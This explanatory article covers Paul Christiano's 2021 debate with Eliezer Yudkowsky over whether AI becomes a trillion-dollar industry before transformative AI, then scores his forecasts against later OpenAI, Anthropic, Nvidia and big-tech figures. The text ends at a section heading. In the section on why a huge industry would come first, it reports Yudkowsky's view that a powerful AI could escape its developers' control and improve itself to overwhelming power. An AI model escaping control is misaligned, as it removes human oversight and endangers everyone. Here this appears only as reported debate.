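# Paul Christiano's prediction that AI becomes a huge industry before transformative AI

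## What did Christiano predict about the AI industry in 2021?

In September 2021, Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, predicted that AI would become one of the world's largest industries before it became transformative, meaning that it changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expected AI revenue and investment to grow for years, eventually into the trillions of dollars, and he expected that industry to build the transformative systems.

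Christiano made the prediction in an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first organizations to study the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, and had recently left to found the Alignment Research Center. They argued on Discord, a chat service, on the night of 14 September and again on 20 and 21 September. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined the later sessions. That November, MIRI published the logs, which contain many half-finished sentences, question marks and numbers that change within minutes. Christiano never wrote out his prediction in one place, so readers have to piece it together from remarks he made with very different degrees of confidence.

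### Slow takeoff and the four-year doubling test

The argument began with Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds*, which he posted on his blog in February 2018. Yudkowsky opened the September 2021 exchange by commenting on it section by section. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI's effects on the world grow from modest to overwhelming. Christiano defended slow takeoff, the view that AI will have very large economic effects in the years before the most powerful systems exist. Yudkowsky defended fast takeoff, the view that overwhelmingly powerful AI can arrive while the economic effects of earlier AI are still comparatively small.

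"Slow" is a confusing word here because Christiano meant a takeoff lasting years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Christiano also argued that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner, because the weaker systems already matter. Yudkowsky thought this disingenuous, replying that the effects come sooner relative to superintelligence but later relative to 2021.

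To make the disagreement measurable, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). Christiano put normal world growth at 3 to 4% a year, which would double output in roughly 18 to 23 years.

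Suppose output grows by 10, 15, 25 and 35% in four successive years. It ends at 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 2.13 times its starting level, so takeoff is slow if the first year of 100% growth comes after that. If growth instead stays at 4% until the year it reaches 100%, output rises only 17% in the four years before, and takeoff is fast. In the essay, Christiano pictured an intermediate stage in which AI drives growth of perhaps 50% a year, and he guessed that this stage would precede 100% growth by years, rather than months or decades.

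A world can pass this test and still change very quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* imagined AI that substitutes perfectly for human labor, so that world output is human output plus AI output, with AI output tripling every year. If human output is 1 unit, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. That world barely passes, although AI goes from about 1% of the economy to three quarters of it in five years. If AI output quadruples each year instead, total output rises only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and takeoff counts as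 fast.

Past economic growth has very rarely failed the test. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for cases where it doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times that number. They found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. Christiano still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate in Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In an online comment, Christiano himself put it at about 30%, with 10 to 20% for the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

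### From ten billion dollars to trillions

When Yudkowsky pressed him on what would happen before transformative AI, Christiano predicted "gradually escalating value of AI in lots of different industries" and rapidly increasing investment. A week later, he forecast AI "rising to absurd levels quite fast".

As a starting point for his prediction, Christiano guessed off the top of his head that research and development (R&D) spending in 2021 was about $10 billion a year in AI and about $100 billion in computer hardware. Ten minutes earlier, he had suggested perhaps $1 billion a year for "all of the relevant technologies".

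From there, he thought, AI could "pretty seamlessly" reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year just by redirecting existing technology R&D. He did not explain how, but the simplest reading is that technology companies would shift money and staff they already had to AI, so this stage would need no vast new source of funds. He expected things to "get crazy" in the last years before transformative AI, with something like Google alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He also expected chip manufacturing to expand so fast that it drove up the price of its inputs, and speculative share prices to finance putting a significant fraction of world output into AI R&D.

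Christiano guessed that investment would by then be "more like trillions", apparently per year. Yudkowsky asked whether the money would come in hope of future profit or because profits were already in the trillions. Christiano answered that it would mostly be hope of future profit, "but also revenues are probably in the trillions?" He was more confident that investment would grow gradually, and said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of total R&D to $1 trillion in a single year.

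The closest thing to a full statement of the prediction is Yudkowsky's attempt to restate it. He asked whether the world-changing system had to sit squarely in the middle of a class of technologies that already earned trillions and attracted trillions in investment. Christiano agreed, provided they could pin down what counted as "a plain and obvious example" of such a technology. He held most firmly that the industry would come before the world-changing system, because he thought slightly weaker systems would already be able to do nearly the same things and so would be worth paying for. He was less firm about the amounts. When Yudkowsky asked why it had to be trillions, Christiano accepted that hundreds of billions would already make it hard for one developer to pull ahead of the rest.

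### The late-stage figures

On 21 September Christiano said he thought it likely that manufacturing and R&D in hardware and software would make up 10 to 20% of GDP by the time AI takes over the work of improving AI from people. In the simplest version of his model, AI output doubles about once a year until that point, then in six months, then in three. He did not say whose GDP he meant, but world output in 2021 was a little under $100 trillion, so 10 to 20% of it would be roughly $10 to 20 trillion a year. In the first conversation he had used the same range for a narrower group, saying that Google was already 1% of the US economy and that he imagined "it and its peers" at 10 to 20%.

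He added that "alien accountants" would value the hardware and software companies at 80% or more of GDP. He seems to have meant that the companies' true worth would far exceed their share of current output. He also thought world output would very likely grow by 10% in a single year before the end.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had begun hiding their numbers behind Discord's spoiler tags so as not to influence each other. Christiano asked what Yudkowsky would think if Google spent $100 billion training one model, with spending across the industry "way bigger". Christiano himself thought this was only a slightly high estimate for a single model. He expected that in practice the money would be spread over several firms, and that spending that much would probably involve big institutional changes and a developer other than Google.

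Before looking at Christiano's hidden number, Yudkowsky guessed that it would be about $10 trillion "or something equally totally shocking". After reading the guess, Christiano wrote that his estimate for the whole project of making transformative AI, including hardware and software manufacturing, R&D and the big data centers, was roughly $10 trillion. He acknowledged that he had offered no estimate of that quantity before seeing Yudkowsky's number, though he said it was the range he often thought about. The figure is therefore weaker than the others as an independent forecast. Christiano added that official accounts might understate the true total several times over, because the pay of the most skilled workers would lag behind the value of their work.

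The $10 trillion figure also doesn't fit well with the share of GDP. If hardware and software came to $10 to 20 trillion a year, the whole project would cost no more than one year of that sector's output. The two figures could be reconciled, since much of the sector's work would have nothing to do with building transformative AI and he may have been thinking of US GDP, but it is probably wiser to treat both as order-of-magnitude estimates.

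### Nearer predictions, and the missing dates

Christiano's closest thing to a prediction that could be checked within a few years was about Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had released that summer. Yudkowsky saw it as a sudden arrival at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it but "still not useful". He predicted that its value would be modest relative to the R&D behind it, "maybe something like" a quick rise to less than $10 million a year, followed by doubling every year. At that rate, a product that starts at $10 million a year would reach $160 million after four years, $320 million after five, and just over $10 billion after ten.

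His other near-term prediction was that Nvidia, which designs the graphics chips (GPUs) that most AI runs on, would do worse in the stock market than other companies exposed to AI, even if a general boom raised its share price. He believed that Nvidia was selling its GPUs at ten times cost and expected competitors to erode that markup over the coming years. He admitted that he had lost a version of this bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor holdings rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%, but said he liked the bet "even more next year".

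Beyond that, he gave almost no calendar dates. He offered to bet on the economic value of language and coding models two, five and ten years out, and on the size of various industries, but the two men never agreed on figures. The only year he tied to the forecast as a whole was 2025. He wrote that his prediction would be wrong if "all hell breaks loose" by then, as long as the phrase meant something like a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) and not merely that things felt crazy.

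The table gives his figures in roughly the order in which he expected the events. "Late" means the last years before transformative AI.

| Figure | What it measures | Date or place in the sequence | How firmly he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $10 billion a year | Investment: AI R&D | 2021 | Rough estimate of the present |
| Under $10 million a year, then doubling annually | Value of one product, Codex | From soon after its 2021 release | "Maybe something like" |
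| A few hundred billion dollars a year | AI revenue | Undated; before the trillions | Fairly confident that it was within easy reach |
| Hundreds of billions of dollars | Investment: Google's spending on automating AI R&D | Late, when things "get crazy" | Illustration |
| Trillions of dollars, apparently per year | Investment: AI R&D | Late | "I guess", with a question mark |
| Trillions of dollars | AI revenue | Late | "Probably", with a question mark |
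| $100 billion | Investment: training one model | Late | Only slightly high, in his view |
| About $10 trillion | Investment: the whole project of building transformative AI | Total up to transformative AI | "Ballpark", given after he had read Yudkowsky's number |
| 10 to 20% of GDP | Share of output: hardware and software manufacturing and R&D | When AI takes over improving AI | "Likely" |
| 80% or more of GDP | Value of those companies to "alien accountants" | When AI takes over improving AI | "Likely" |
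| 10% in one year | Growth of world output | Before the end | "Very likely" |
| Doubling in four years before doubling in one | Growth of world output | Order of events only | About two chances in three |

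## Why would a huge industry come first, and why did Yudkowsky disagree?

Christiano argued that AI would become hugely profitable before it became transformative, because developers want useful systems and work on usefulness directly, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Most of this argument was already in the 2018 essay that he and Yudkowsky spent their first evening disputing. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which could already change the world almost as much. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much, train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and make enormous profits for six months. The same reasoning applies to that earlier investment, and so on back to systems that are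 only modestly profitable. Investors therefore put in large sums years before anyone can build an AI that could take over the world. By the time such an AI is possible, many well-funded groups have already found the large, cheap improvements, and the remaining ones are small and expensive.

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would exist first, though perhaps only for an hour, but he denied that it would have nearly the same effects. He thought earlier systems often contain 95% of the technology but have less than 10% of the impact. He knew of no company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano answered that his claim was about what systems can do, and that he had no strong view about how much technology they share. He argued that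 if the decisive system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first.

Yudkowsky also attacked the step about raising half the money. He thought an AI that could transform the world quickly, despite resistance from institutions, would already be strong enough to escape control. He expected sensible developers to hold it back and careless ones to end the world instead of making a profit. He accepted that someone might profit from selling a superhuman translator for six months, but he didn't think this would change the outcome. Christiano also worried about losing control of AI, but he considered that danger almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff.

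### Innovations and industries

When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed on 21 September, Yudkowsky suggested that they disagreed about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, would arrive like an innovation or behave like a performance measure across an entire large industry. Christiano adopted the contrast. An innovation can jump because hardly anyone was working on the problem, so one good team can exceed everything that came before. But innovations usually start out crude and of little economic value. After the Wright Flyer, for example, aircraft had to get much better before they mattered. By that stage a technology has attracted the money and competitors of an industry, and big jumps become rare. Christiano thought deep learning, the neural-network method behind modern AI, was already a "stereotypical industry".

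He wouldn't be much surprised if people spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year, but he would be astonished if someone spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year.

Some of AI's history counted against Christiano's view. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky saw this as a clear break in the trend. Christiano replied that lone programmers had set the earlier pace and that a large lab had now entered the field. But after reviewing the ratings, he guessed that the successor program AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule.

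The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, was even harder to square with Christiano's view. In a later session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed how large an improvement a single clever idea could bring. Christiano said he would be surprised if one helped more than spending four times as much on computing. He then looked up the original transformer paper and read its gains as worth roughly 100 times the computing for English–German translation and 10 times for English–French. He conceded that this counted against him. He predicted that such jumps would shrink as fields became more crowded, to less than tenfold in machine translation already and less than twofold in the tasks that make AI transformative. In 2021 he had only a few data points for this trend.

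Yudkowsky doubted that investors are so alert to future profits. He said Christiano's view implied that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. If investors behaved that way, he argued, companies would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid-19, because the profits from a fast vaccine were easy to foresee. Christiano counted AI labs' failure to invest in larger models as evidence for Yudkowsky, but he saw more evidence for his own view and expected speculative investment to grow with the stakes.

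### Thresholds

Smooth inputs can still produce abrupt results. Yudkowsky's favorite example was the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor in which each generation of neutrons produces the next, multiplied by some factor. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.999 and rises about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next, could have a similar threshold, where improvements dwindle below it and compound just above it.

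Christiano replied that human researchers already improve AI at a measurable rate. An AI that did this work more slowly than they do would add little, and it would overtake them when it was about as fast as they are. Takeoff would therefore begin at roughly the existing pace of progress and accelerate from there.

Ajeya Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky identify their disagreement, which was about how long a given AI system would need, without human help, to improve itself to overwhelming power. They agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would never do it. Christiano guessed that the first systems able to do it would need a long time, and that the time would then fall smoothly, perhaps halving each year. At that rate, a system that needs two years would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, so the slower system would reach overwhelming power first. Yudkowsky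 agreed that the two-year system would appear first, but not that it would appear as much as two years earlier. As Cotra put it, Yudkowsky expected the time to drop from infinity to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large one. Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement.

General intelligence has appeared only once, through evolution, and Christiano and Yudkowsky interpreted that case in opposite ways. By Yudkowsky's estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano had answered in his essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because whatever evolution was selecting for, it found a small design change that produced very wide ability, and AI researchers could find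 one too.

Christiano later attributed the difference between chimpanzees and humans mainly to brain size and neuron count, which would make it a matter of scale. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, supported him in a later discussion with Yudkowsky. Primates pack their neurons unusually tightly. For example, a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex as a capybara's 76-gram brain. Shulman leaned toward seeing this as better hardware rather than a new algorithm, but said nobody had shown it conclusively.

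In an exchange with Christiano that November, Yudkowsky imagined an investor who cared only about running speed. This investor would keep improving cheetahs until very late, because human intelligence produced nothing faster than a cheetah until people had enough of it to build fast vehicles. Christiano objected that humans are also great at breeding animals, so a modest amount of intelligence should already have helped the cheetah business. Similarly, a half-finished general intelligence would earn money early and attract investment if it helped people with the work they already do. If it didn't, investors may reasonably ignore it until it is close to overwhelming.

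### Regulation, competition and earnings

Yudkowsky also thought governments wouldn't let AI earn trillions before it transformed the world. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but then had to wait years for permission to sell it. Cars that could drive themselves 99% of the time were worth almost nothing, because nobody would build new cities with fenced roads for them. He thought the modern economy "rejects improvement based on small amounts of cleverness", and he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended. His exception was Bitcoin, which stayed ahead of regulators long enough to reach a trillion dollars.

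Christiano answered by listing factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and the many other things that go into data centers. He thought some governments would block such construction, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He didn't expect rapid growth to begin in housing or medicine, Yudkowsky's usual examples.

Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector and found many places where AI could grow. Manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already permitted robotic factories. Finance was worth over a trillion and software close to half a trillion, and hardly anyone regulated how companies wrote software. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and serve many more clients. Yudkowsky complained that Shulman had listed hopeful factors and made no allowance for disasters. Shulman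 replied that historical growth figures already include a normal rate of insanity and error, and that AI would still be very large after allowing for it. Christiano and Shulman seem to have had the stronger argument on this objection, because it would hold only if nearly every large sector in nearly every country stayed closed to AI.

Competition can also keep earnings low. Yudkowsky pointed out that companies selling similar coding tools may earn far less than the value they create, and that better technology may not change this much. Suppose a coding assistant saves each user $10,000 a year and costs $1,000 a year to run. A single seller might charge several thousand dollars, but two sellers with nearly identical products may push the price down toward $1,000, leaving users with most of the gain. Christiano expected something similar in machine translation, guessing that by 2024 it would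 match a good bilingual speaker but bring in only tens of millions of dollars a year because Google would mostly give it away. Modest AI revenue would therefore count against his forecast of trillions, but it wouldn't show that AI had little economic effect.

### The prototype beside the industry

Just before they stopped on the first night, Yudkowsky added that the world might well put a trillion dollars into what looks like AI research, and the decisive system could still be "a weird prototype off to one side of that". Society spent heavily on travel, but the Wright brothers built the Flyer outside that effort. Similarly, a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo using Google's chips while other companies were putting billions into better software.

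If he is right, a huge industry and a fast takeoff can both occur, because competition smooths progress only on the methods that competitors are working on. Imagine an industry that spends $1 trillion a year, nearly all of it on improving familiar systems and only $50 million on an unusual method. If one lab puts $1 billion into that method, it raises spending on it twentyfold while using 0.1% of the industry's budget. If the method then generalizes far better than anything else, capabilities will jump, and the money spent elsewhere won't have made the jump smaller. Christiano would have been right that the industry would be huge but wrong to infer gradual progress from its size.

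Christiano answered that anything that helped with general problem-solving would also help with the things people already do with machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff", and so it would draw money early. In November Yudkowsky asked him whether his view depended on AGI coming out of the mainstream, and Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected any line of work that led to transformative AI to be far more crowded than language models were in 2021, when he estimated that they were a thousandth to a ten-thousandth the size of the semiconductor industry.

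Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play, perhaps a quarter of the data its predecessor needed. Yudkowsky first thought the result falsified Christiano's view. Christiano said a fourfold gain was only mildly surprising, because few people had worked on the problem and it had almost no commercial value. He would be surprised "for real" if the same result proved crucial to robotics. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfying, since he expected the path to AGI to run through a similarly neglected area. He allowed that it might instead run through an area attracting heavy investment, but thought that less likely.

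### Why they never bet on revenue

Codex looked like an obvious thing to bet on. Christiano expected its value to double steadily from a small base, and Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted a specific figure to bet above or below, because a sudden jump in value would surprise him more than Yudkowsky, but the product's failure would not. Yudkowsky then suggested that he should win if Codex's income looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential, but they had no way to measure jumpiness. Both also doubted that income was a good measure. Christiano said that programmers might adopt even a sudden breakthrough gradually, and that competition might keep it from showing up in income at all.

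Codex wasn't the only topic on which the two struggled to find a bet. Yudkowsky thought someone could come from nowhere with a model that ended the world, but because of regulation he didn't expect anyone to do so with a model that earned a fortune. Revenue was Christiano's most general measure of whether an AI mattered, and he and Yudkowsky agreed about it until very late. For most other quantities they both started from existing trends, so each suspected the other would name the same number. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, concluded that they probably couldn't make a bet that resolved before the end, since they agreed about nearly everything up to the moment when Yudkowsky expected general intelligence to appear. A bet on world output growing 10% in one year had a similar flaw, because Yudkowsky could win it only after the world had ended.

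They did exchange odds on mathematics, where others judge the results. In the comments under the published log, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

### What each said would count as evidence

Without a bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to name events that would favor one view over the other. Yudkowsky said that single AGI projects costing more than $50 billion would weakly favor Christiano's view, since he could imagine reading such a headline years before the end even if his own view was right. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be strong evidence, perhaps 20 times as probable on Christiano's view as on his own. An observer who had considered Yudkowsky's view four times as likely as Christiano's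 would then consider Christiano's five times as likely as Yudkowsky's.

On 21 September Yudkowsky applied the $50 billion figure to "particular AGI megaprojects". When Christiano and colleagues returned to the subject, Yudkowsky spoke of $50 billion invested in a model and $10 trillion to train one, whereas Christiano's own $10 trillion covered the whole effort, including chip factories. Comparing the whole industry's spending with $50 billion would therefore make Christiano's case look stronger than it is under Yudkowsky's test. Yudkowsky also said that salaries of $20 million a year for ordinary, fairly good programmers would count in Christiano's favor.

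Christiano said that low overall growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, even though Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it. So would AI that looked very capable but added little value. As examples, he suggested AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small, and a DeepMind demonstration worth ten times the lab's research costs. Shulman said he would think Yudkowsky was right if errors on programming or on problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest, suddenly plunged because of one local discovery rather than because developers had scaled up their models.

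Yudkowsky also proposed a test: whether a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, well before AI had lifted world economic growth. He thought such a proof would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance of a machine proof before sustained growth of 7% a year at one in three. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years and 65% if it took longer. If those figures are roughly comparable, a proof would favor Yudkowsky's view by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.

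Growth in the use of AI chips turned out to be a poor test of the disagreement. Shulman predicted that it would continue at enormous rates and that the buyers would profit. Yudkowsky found this fairly plausible on his own view, partly because it was already happening and partly because AI could be profitable in peripheral parts of the economy, such as entertainment or chatbot companions, without making factories, chips or power plants cheaper to build. He would have been more impressed by a chip industry that used AI throughout production, with no other bottlenecks, because each generation of chips would then help to make the next.

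## How large has the AI industry become since 2021?

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $120 billion a year, and the four biggest data center builders planned to invest up to $740 billion in 2026. When Christiano made his prediction, OpenAI had very little revenue and Anthropic was a few months old. Investment has since reached the hundreds of billions of dollars, but revenue has reached that range only on a generous count, and neither is yet in the trillions.

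The table shows the growth in billions of dollars. The number in brackets is each year's figure as a multiple of the previous year's. Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips.

| Year | OpenAI, run-rate revenue at year-end | Anthropic, run-rate revenue at year-end | Nvidia, data-center sales in the year to the following January | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, capital expenditure |
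|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not published | None | 10.6 | About 130 |
| 2022 | Under 0.03 (whole year's revenue) | Little or none | 15.0 (×1.4) | About 155 (×1.2) |
| 2023 | 2 | About 0.1 | 47.5 (×3.2) | About 150 (×1.0) |
| 2024 | 6 (×3) | About 1 (×10) | 115.2 (×2.4) | About 245 (×1.6) |
| 2025 | Over 20 (×3.3) | About 9 (×9) | 193.7 (×1.7) | About 410 (×1.7) |
| 2026 | About 50 at the end of November (×2.5) | About 68 in the third quarter (×7.6) | Year not over | Up to 740 planned (×1.8) |

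OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's come from company statements. The capital expenditure totals up to 2024 are rounded sums from the companies' accounts and vary by tens of billions of dollars depending on how leased equipment is counted. Tom's Hardware reported the $410 billion total for 2025. Fortune reported the 2026 plans in October: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta.

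### Did revenue rise smoothly?

The clearest jump in revenue followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI had expected less than $30 million of revenue that year, according to Fortune, and a year later its annualized revenue was about $2 billion. That is roughly a 70-fold rise, though comparing a full year's revenue with a year-end pace exaggerates it. But the jump started from almost nothing, and Microsoft had by then committed more than $10 billion to OpenAI. Christiano's view allowed for modest jumps like this one, which was far below the $100 billion a year that would have astonished him.

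Another surge came with coding agents, programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision. Anthropic made its agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025 and said in February 2026 that Claude Code's run-rate revenue was more than $2.5 billion. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's total revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarter-over-quarter growth was about 144% in the second quarter of 2026, which puts first-quarter revenue at about $4.8 billion, and slowed to 47% in the third.

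OpenAI's growth was uneven too. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter after a slower period, helped by newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

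The two companies' combined run rate has grown more steadily than either company's own. It rose from about $2.1 billion at the end of 2023 to $7 billion, $29 billion and then about $118 billion, increasing 3.3, 4.1 and 4.1 times. Three growth rates are too few to establish a trend, and year-end figures don't show changes within each year. Still, at least since 2023, revenue has looked more like fast exponential growth than a series of jumps from isolated breakthroughs.

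### What the figures measure

When sales are growing, run-rate revenue is higher than recognized revenue, the amount a company has earned in a period. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion works out to $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of September was already about $50 billion because it earned more in the last month of the quarter than in the first. Anthropic's $68 billion in the table is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, so it is the more conservative of the two figures.

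The columns overlap, so adding them together could count the same activity several times. When Microsoft buys Nvidia chips, the same money is Microsoft's capital expenditure and Nvidia's revenue. When Anthropic rents those chips, it pays Microsoft partly with money from its own customers, and that payment is also Microsoft's revenue. The capital expenditure column also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other large builders, such as Oracle and the Chinese technology companies.

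Some suppliers also finance their customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. The chips and data centers are real, but some of the demand for them depends on the sellers' own money. If investors lost confidence, chip sales could fall much faster than the public's use of AI.

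Revenue is also a poor guide to profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). That means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it took in. Anthropic was much closer to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Nolan attributes most of that to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

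Revenue also doesn't measure how much AI benefits its users. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so their benefit hardly appears in OpenAI's accounts, while some companies probably pay for subscriptions that their employees rarely use. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, even as customers used its models more.

### Scoring the forecasts

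Christiano thought AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year fairly easily. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $120 billion a year, perhaps a third to a half of that amount. Nvidia's data-center sales were $194 billion in the year to January 2026, so the forecast has roughly come true if chips count as AI revenue. But Nvidia's customers bought most of those chips in the hope of later sales, so it seems fairer to count what users pay for AI, and by that measure the forecast is on course but not yet fulfilled.

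His forecast that investment would rise quickly but without a sudden jump has been more accurate. The four companies' capital expenditure has grown by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 each year since 2023. It has never grown tenfold in one year, a jump that would have moved Christiano toward Yudkowsky's view. The money has also come largely from where he expected, since established technology companies redirected their own profits into AI before borrowing heavily for it.

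Annual investment in AI hasn't reached trillions of dollars. If the four companies carry out their plans, they will have spent about $1.8 trillion from 2021 to 2026 on AI and everything else. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $10 trillion that Christiano guessed for the whole project of building transformative AI. Counting other companies' spending and leaving out warehouses and ordinary cloud computing would change the total, but no reasonable adjustment brings it close to $10 trillion.

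In another of Christiano's illustrations, Google alone spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Alphabet's planned $205 billion is a similar amount, but only part of it goes to AI research of any kind, because the company's data centers also run its search engine, its advertising and its cloud customers' software.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both exist to build AGI or something close to it, have passed Yudkowsky's $50 billion mark if a whole company counts as a single project. OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion and Anthropic's were $17.5 billion, equivalent to about $84 billion and $70 billion a year. However, a large part of this spending pays for serving customers.

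If a project means training one model, no developer has reported spending close to $50 billion on one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, only a small part of it on the final training runs of models it released. Budgets have grown a great deal since then, but spending on a single model is still well below Christiano's figure of $100 billion.

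Of Christiano's forecasts, the one about the industry's share of output is furthest from coming true. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so $740 billion of capital expenditure is about 0.6% of it, or 2.3% of American output. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of world output. Christiano's forecast of 10 to 20% covered all hardware and software manufacturing and R&D, a much wider category than AI. The research firm Gartner forecast a little over $6 trillion of worldwide spending on information technology in 2026, which would be about 5% of world output. A figure comparable to Christiano's would be lower, because Gartner's total includes telephone and internet service and measures sales, whereas GDP subtracts the inputs that each company buys from others.

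World output is growing at about 3% a year, as it was before 2021. Christiano thought 10% growth very likely, but he expected it, the 10 to 20% share and the trillions of dollars only in the last years before transformative AI, so these unfulfilled predictions could still come true.

### The Codex forecast was too low

Christiano gave both a starting value and a growth rate for only one product, Codex. If that value was $10 million in 2022, the top of his range, and doubled every year, it would reach $40 million in 2024 and $160 million in 2026.

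Codex's first big commercial use was GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that Microsoft began selling to individual programmers in June 2022. By mid-2024, Copilot was a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018, according to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. GitHub was earning a few hundred million dollars a year in 2018, so Copilot was earning several times the $40 million that Christiano's path gives for 2024.

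Claude Code's $2.5 billion in February 2026 is about 16 times the $160 million that annual doubling from $10 million, the rate Christiano suggested, would give for that year. Reaching $2.5 billion from $10 million in four years requires roughly quadrupling each year (250^(1/4) ≈ 4.0). Cursor, another coding tool, reached $1 billion of run-rate revenue in November 2025. Its revenue partly overlaps with Anthropic's and OpenAI's because it pays them for many of the models it uses.

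This comparison is too hard on Christiano. He was talking about one product, Codex, and OpenAI withdrew the original Codex models in 2023, later reusing the name for a coding agent. Claude Code is a different company's product, and it is easy to pick the most successful tool in a large market after the fact. He also hedged his numbers heavily. But Copilot, a direct descendant of Codex, also exceeded his projections, so he seems to have underestimated how quickly people would pay for AI that writes code. This counts somewhat against him, because his view leaves less room than Yudkowsky's for big jumps in value.

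### The Nvidia forecast failed

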